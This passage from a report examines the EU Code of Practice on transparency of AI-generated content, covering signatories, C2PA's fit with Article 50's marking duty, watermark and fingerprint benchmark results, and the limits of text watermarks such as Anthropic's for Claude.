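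Signing the Code is voluntary and does not prove that a company complies with the law. Delbianco and colleagues contrast the Code with harmonised standards, which are official European technical standards. Companies that follow those standards are legally presumed to conform, but companies that sign the Code are not. Authorities can still investigate whether a signatory does what it promised.

A signatory mainly gains predictability. Authorities will focus on whether it follows the Code and may reduce a fine because of its efforts. The signatory can also use the same evidence in every EU country.

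A company that does not sign the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies with Article 50. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, the company should document its measures and explain how they satisfy Article 50. It may also have to compare those measures with the Code's in a gap analysis, and may receive more requests for information or access.

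As the Commission says, the Code formally adds no obligations to the law. But the gap analysis makes the Code a standard of comparison even for companies that reject it. A provider that uses a different marking method can still comply, but will probably have to explain why its method is as good as the Code's.

### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 had signed both.

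Companies that make AI models or sell marking and detection tools may sign the provider section even though Article 50(2) does not bind them, so its 103 signatories are not all providers of generators. In the deployer section, seven local offices of the advertising agency McCann and seven of Universal Media each count as a separate signatory.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Code's provider section. Generative AI companies that did not sign the Accord, including Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Synthesia, also signed the provider section. Accord signatories Adobe, Amazon, ElevenLabs, IBM, Snap, Stability AI, TikTok, Truepic and X had signed neither section of the Code as of 18 November.

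Adobe's absence is notable because Adobe founded the CAI. The list doesn't include reasons, and declining to sign is not a breach. Adobe may already mark its output well enough to satisfy Article 50, but because it hasn't signed, it has to show this to the authorities itself.

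## Can C2PA serve as the standard for the EU marking duty?

C2PA can supply one of the two marks that the EU's Code of Practice requires on most AI-generated content, and there is no serious alternative to it for marking images, audio and video this way. It does not supply the other mark, an imperceptible watermark, and it helps little with text that people copy and paste.

### Why the rules point to C2PA without naming it

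Article 50 does not specify a marking technique. Under the European Commission's Code, companies that sign the provider section must record in a file's metadata whether AI generated or manipulated the content. They must also digitally sign and time-stamp that record so that later tampering can be detected. The Code does not mention C2PA here. The drafters probably left it out on purpose, since they did name particular standards for making detectors accessible to people with disabilities.

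IPTC argues that C2PA is nevertheless "the only technology that meets these criteria". This is right in practice for images, audio and video, but too strong as a general claim. PDF files, for example, have long supported digital signatures with time stamps, and a company could use one to protect a note that AI wrote the document. PDF signatures are no use for a photograph or a song, however. A company's own private signed format would not qualify either, because signatories must also follow established standards or best practices for metadata, so that anyone can detect the marks.

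Under the Code, a signatory may in future use a technique other than C2PA, even a single one, if it proves to the authorities that the technique is at least as effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. No recognised tests for this exist yet, so a company would have to rely on its own documented testing.

Becoming a formal standard would strengthen C2PA's position, because Article 50 refers to technical standards as possible evidence of the state of the art. The C2PA specification has been going through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as ISO 22144. It was still a draft in 2025, and it is unclear whether ISO has published a final version since.

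Publication by ISO would not make C2PA a European harmonised standard, however. That requires a request from the European Commission, adoption by a European standards body and a reference in the EU's Official Journal. No harmonised standard for marking appears to exist yet, and one might help companies less than they expect. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, products that follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but this presumption does not cover Article 50.

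### What a signatory has to build

The Code requires two layers, signed metadata and a watermark, because its drafters concluded that no single technique yet has all four qualities the Act requires. One layer is enough for free-form text and for physical products that keep their output inside a closed environment. Companies may add fingerprints or logs of their output, but cannot rely on those alone.

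Signatories must also try to keep metadata marks already in files that users feed into their AI systems. Their terms of use must forbid deliberately removing these marks, though providers of open-source systems need only describe leaving them in place as good practice. Signatories may not sell or advertise tools for getting around the marks.

Each signatory must offer a detector for every kind of mark it uses. The detector can be a public specification, a program or an online service. Where feasible, it must show whether its results come from metadata, a watermark or something else, and users must be able to download a signed copy of the results. Detection is normally free, but a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very many requests if its detector is expensive to run. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society groups never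 pay.

Watermarks create a further problem, because each company's watermark generally needs its own detector. Signatories must therefore make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, through at least one of four routes:

1. a public, industry-standard access method that sends a query to the relevant detectors and returns results that other tools can interpret;
2. a publicly readable signpost in the content, which shows software which detector to use;
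3. a shared detector that a group of signatories runs and any other signatory can join;
4. another solution that achieves comparable interoperability.

The second draft of the Code would have required a publicly readable watermark for audio, images and video, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields. The final version makes it one option among others. This gives companies more freedom, but if some choose a signpost and others a shared detector, a newspaper may still need several tools. The deadline also binds only signatories, which do not include Adobe, ElevenLabs or Stability AI.

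C2PA's soft-binding system is already close to the Code's first route. It gives different companies' watermarks a common lookup method, but the lookup returns a stored manifest, while the first route requires a result showing whether the content carries a company's mark.

### One picture after an upload

Suppose a company that makes an image generator has signed the Code. It adds a C2PA manifest and a watermark to the picture of the flooded high street, and a user posts the picture on a platform that discards metadata. A newspaper editor saves the posted copy and tries to find out where it came from.

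| What the editor checks | What the editor can learn | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The manifest in the file | Nothing, because the platform discarded it | |
| The watermark | That this company's system generated or altered the picture | The watermark survived, and the editor found the right detector |
| A stored copy of the manifest | What the signer recorded about the original | Somebody stored a copy that a watermark or fingerprint can lead to |
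| Forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI without any mark | An estimate | The company chose to offer it; the Code's drafters considered the technique too immature to require |

The watermark is thus the only required layer that still works, and for now checking for it takes some effort. IPTC notes that fact-checkers have to upload an image by hand to each AI company's detector. If one detector finds nothing, the image may still have come from another company's system.

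The platform has broken no rule, and even platforms whose owners signed the Code have made no firm commitment to preserve marks. Meta, for instance, signed the provider section and also runs social networks. It must try to keep the manifest when a user gives the flood picture to a Meta AI system for editing, but the Code only encourages it to do so when the user posts the same picture on Instagram.

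Marks also disappear outside platforms. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) describes content passing from a generator to an editing tool, a publishing system and an agency before it reaches the public. The operator at each step may drop the metadata while assuming that someone else is responsible for it. The law firm advises buyers of AI tools to require in their contracts that marks be preserved.

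### C2PA against the four legal qualities

The Code applies the four qualities to all of a company's marks together, so C2PA does not have to pass every test by itself.

C2PA is strongest on interoperability. Anyone can build a checker from the public specification, and the Code's drafters thought signed metadata was the only kind of mark that already had suitable standards.

C2PA is also highly reliable while the manifest and the file are intact. The hash check works equally well on a thumbnail and a feature film, and it practically never identifies an unmarked file as marked. The remaining risks are that signers make false statements or that someone steals their signing keys.

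Effectiveness is harder to judge, because the Code sets no numerical test for it. People must be able to get the result and understand it. A manifest can include the generator and the date, which gives an editor more information than "watermark found". But C2PA's distinction between "valid" and "trusted" records is easy to misread. The Code only encourages signatories to test whether people understand the results, so evidence on this may remain limited.

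C2PA on its own is not robust enough. The Code lists ordinary changes that marks should survive, including recompression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning. Any of these normally breaks the link between the manifest and the picture. The Code also counts detecting tampering with a mark as part of robustness. C2PA is excellent at revealing changes to a manifest, but deleting the manifest leaves no evidence.

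A company that uses C2PA therefore depends on its watermark for robustness, with a fingerprint as an optional backup.

### How well watermarks and fingerprints work

In a benchmark published in October 2026, Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 12 watermarking methods in 39 configurations and 35 fingerprinting methods, all openly available. They watermarked 85 images, 46 audio clips and 6 video clips, then applied 32 routine changes such as JPEG compression, cropping and conversion to MP3. To test fingerprinting, they searched registries of up to 98,985 images for altered copies. They set the match thresholds on one group of unregistered files and measured false matches on another.

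PixelSeal gave the best balance of quality, robustness and cost for images and video, as did AudioSeal for audio. The best fingerprinting method found 75.5 percent of altered images at a false-match rate of one in ten million per comparison, but its developers had trained it on data that is not available for commercial use. DINOv2, the best method with a permissive licence, found 65.0 percent.

In a separate test, the researchers ran both techniques on the same altered copies. At least one of the two succeeded for 69 percent of the images, so a company that used both would still have failed on nearly a third. Adding a watermark also changed 62.0 percent of images so much that ISCC, an openly standardised fingerprint, no longer matched them to the originals. A company that wants both should probably compute the fingerprint after it adds the watermark.

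The standard detector for TrustMark, the watermark that Adobe's lookup service uses, also gave false alarms. Depending on the variant, it reported a mark in 5 to 13 of the 85 unmarked test images (5.9 to 15.3 percent).

The researchers recommend checking for the particular message that the watermark should contain. Unmarked content should match each bit of that message with a probability of one half, like a coin toss. If a message has *n* bits, the chance that at least *k* of them match by accident is

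*P* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) / 2^*n*, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*.

A detector that requires 74 of TrustMark's 100 bits to match has a false-alarm rate below one in a million. A 16-bit message cannot reach that rate, because even a perfect match happens by chance about once in 65,000 tries. This test should suit the EU duty well, since a provider could put the same "made by our AI" message in every picture.

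The benchmark did not cover proprietary image watermarks such as Google's SynthID, its watermark tests did not include determined attackers, and its six video clips are too few for firm conclusions. The Code also sets no pass mark, so a regulator could not tell from these numbers alone whether 69 percent is enough.

### Text that people copy and paste

A PDF or Word file can carry a manifest, but the manifest is lost when someone copies a paragraph into an email. The Code therefore accepts a watermark alone for free-form text, and requires one in passages longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words.

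Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced such a watermark in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched since 2 August support marking from the start, and the company is working on support for older ones. Anthropic also attaches C2PA records to files. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic to add text watermarks to future Claude models* that the company applies the watermark worldwide because it has no reliable way to limit it by region.

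The law firm Barnes & Thornburg pointed out in *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* that users cannot turn the watermark off. It also warned businesses that the watermark fulfils Anthropic's duty but does not settle whether the businesses themselves must label what they publish.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its watermark detector may miss text that is short, heavily rewritten or mixed with other writing. Anthropic also warned that the detector may find a watermark in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated.

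The second limitation fits poorly with Article 50's exemption for standard editing, which means corrected or translated text needs no mark. The law does not forbid marking such text, but a teacher or employer could easily take the mark as proof that a machine wrote it, when the mark is better evidence that Claude processed the text than that Claude composed it.

Anthropic currently limits access to the detector to a group that includes selected business customers that need to check their own output, and it plans to widen access. The Code allows companies to restrict text detectors while the technology remains unreliable, as long as verified experts such as fact-checkers and researchers can use them.

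### Why ordinary editing defeats short watermarks

Delbianco and colleagues measured how editing affects a small simulated watermark, similar in principle to the one Google uses for text. At each step, the generator draws two candidate tokens and uses a secret key to give each a pseudorandom 0 or 1. If only one candidate has a 1, the generator picks that one. A detector with the key counts the 1s in a passage.

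In unmarked text, a 1 appears about half the time. In marked text, the probability is 1/2 + (1 − *C*)/4, where *C* is the chance that both draws produce the same token. If the next word is equally likely to be either of two words, *C* is 0.5 and the probability rises to 62.5 percent. If only one word can come next, *C* is 1 and the signal disappears. Predictable text, such as a standard legal clause, is therefore hard to mark even if the editor doesn't change it.

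In one of the simulation's settings, the share of 1s in a marked passage is on average 9.5 percentage points above half. If an editor replaces a tenth of the tokens, about 59 percent of that signal remains, so a 200-token passage has on average about 11 more 1s than unmarked text. But the count in unmarked text typically varies by about 7 by chance, so a detector with a 1 percent rate of false accusations needs an excess of about 16, which most marked passages edited this way don't reach.

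The simulation results are consistent with this. After such editing, Delbianco and colleagues' detector confirmed the watermark in only 23.9 percent of marked 200-token passages and was inconclusive for about two-thirds. At 3,200 tokens, it confirmed 89.9 percent, close to the method's maximum.

A badly calibrated detector does worse. When the researchers calibrated theirs on unedited text and then replaced 15 percent of the tokens, it missed between 80 and 99.8 percent of marked passages. A company that tests only unedited output could therefore report good results even if its detector misses most of the edited text that people encounter.

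Real detectors may perform differently because commercial watermarks can use several rounds of selection where the simulation used one, and human editors also insert, delete and rephrase text. But the simulation shows why the Code's 200-token threshold is a poor guide to when a detector can give a conclusive result. Product reviews and single messages, whose origin people may well dispute, are often near or below that length.

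### Testing, open models and missing history

Under the Code, companies mostly test their own marks. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories use internal ones, and involving outside experts is optional. Authorities can demand the documentation and access to the detectors, and researchers can use image, audio and video detectors for free to run their own tests. Even with these checks, outsiders cannot easily compare companies that choose different test material and define success differently.

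Delbianco and colleagues add that companies may have an incentive not to improve their text detectors. A company may restrict its detector because it is unreliable, and would lose that discretion if it improved the detector. The restriction is supposed to be temporary, but it ends only when better detectors become the state of the art, which depends partly on the same companies.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, argued in its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026) that companies owed the public summaries of their compliance measures and test results because the Code would give companies a presumption of conformity. The final Code requires companies to show their documentation to authorities but not to publish it. It also gives no presumption of conformity, which weakens WITNESS's argument. Publication would still have been worthwhile,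 since the lack of comparable public data made the 2024 Accord so hard to assess.

Open models leave a larger gap. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make the model work, and anyone can then run the model on their own computer. WITNESS warned that private individuals who do this, including those who spread disinformation, have no marking duty. It urged the drafters to keep a requirement to build marks into the models. It acknowledged real feasibility problems, but thought that model developers, people who adapt the models and hosting sites could share the work. The final Code only encourages developers to build in marks. This follows the structure of Article 50(2), but it means the law has the least effect on the people with the most reason to avoid marking.

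WITNESS had more success on privacy. It complained that the second draft had no explicit privacy safeguard for signed metadata, the part of the Code that most companies would use. Under the final version, companies that add further details are to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. The Code also recommends a separate place in the metadata for such information.

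WITNESS also wanted companies to record which tools and models were used on a file, and in what order, while protecting personal information. C2PA can already store that history. The final Code makes recording it optional, so a company can comply with a signed record that contains little more than the fact that AI generated or altered the content. An editor who finds such a record on a news photograph of a flood could not tell from it whether AI had removed a lamp post or added the floodwater.
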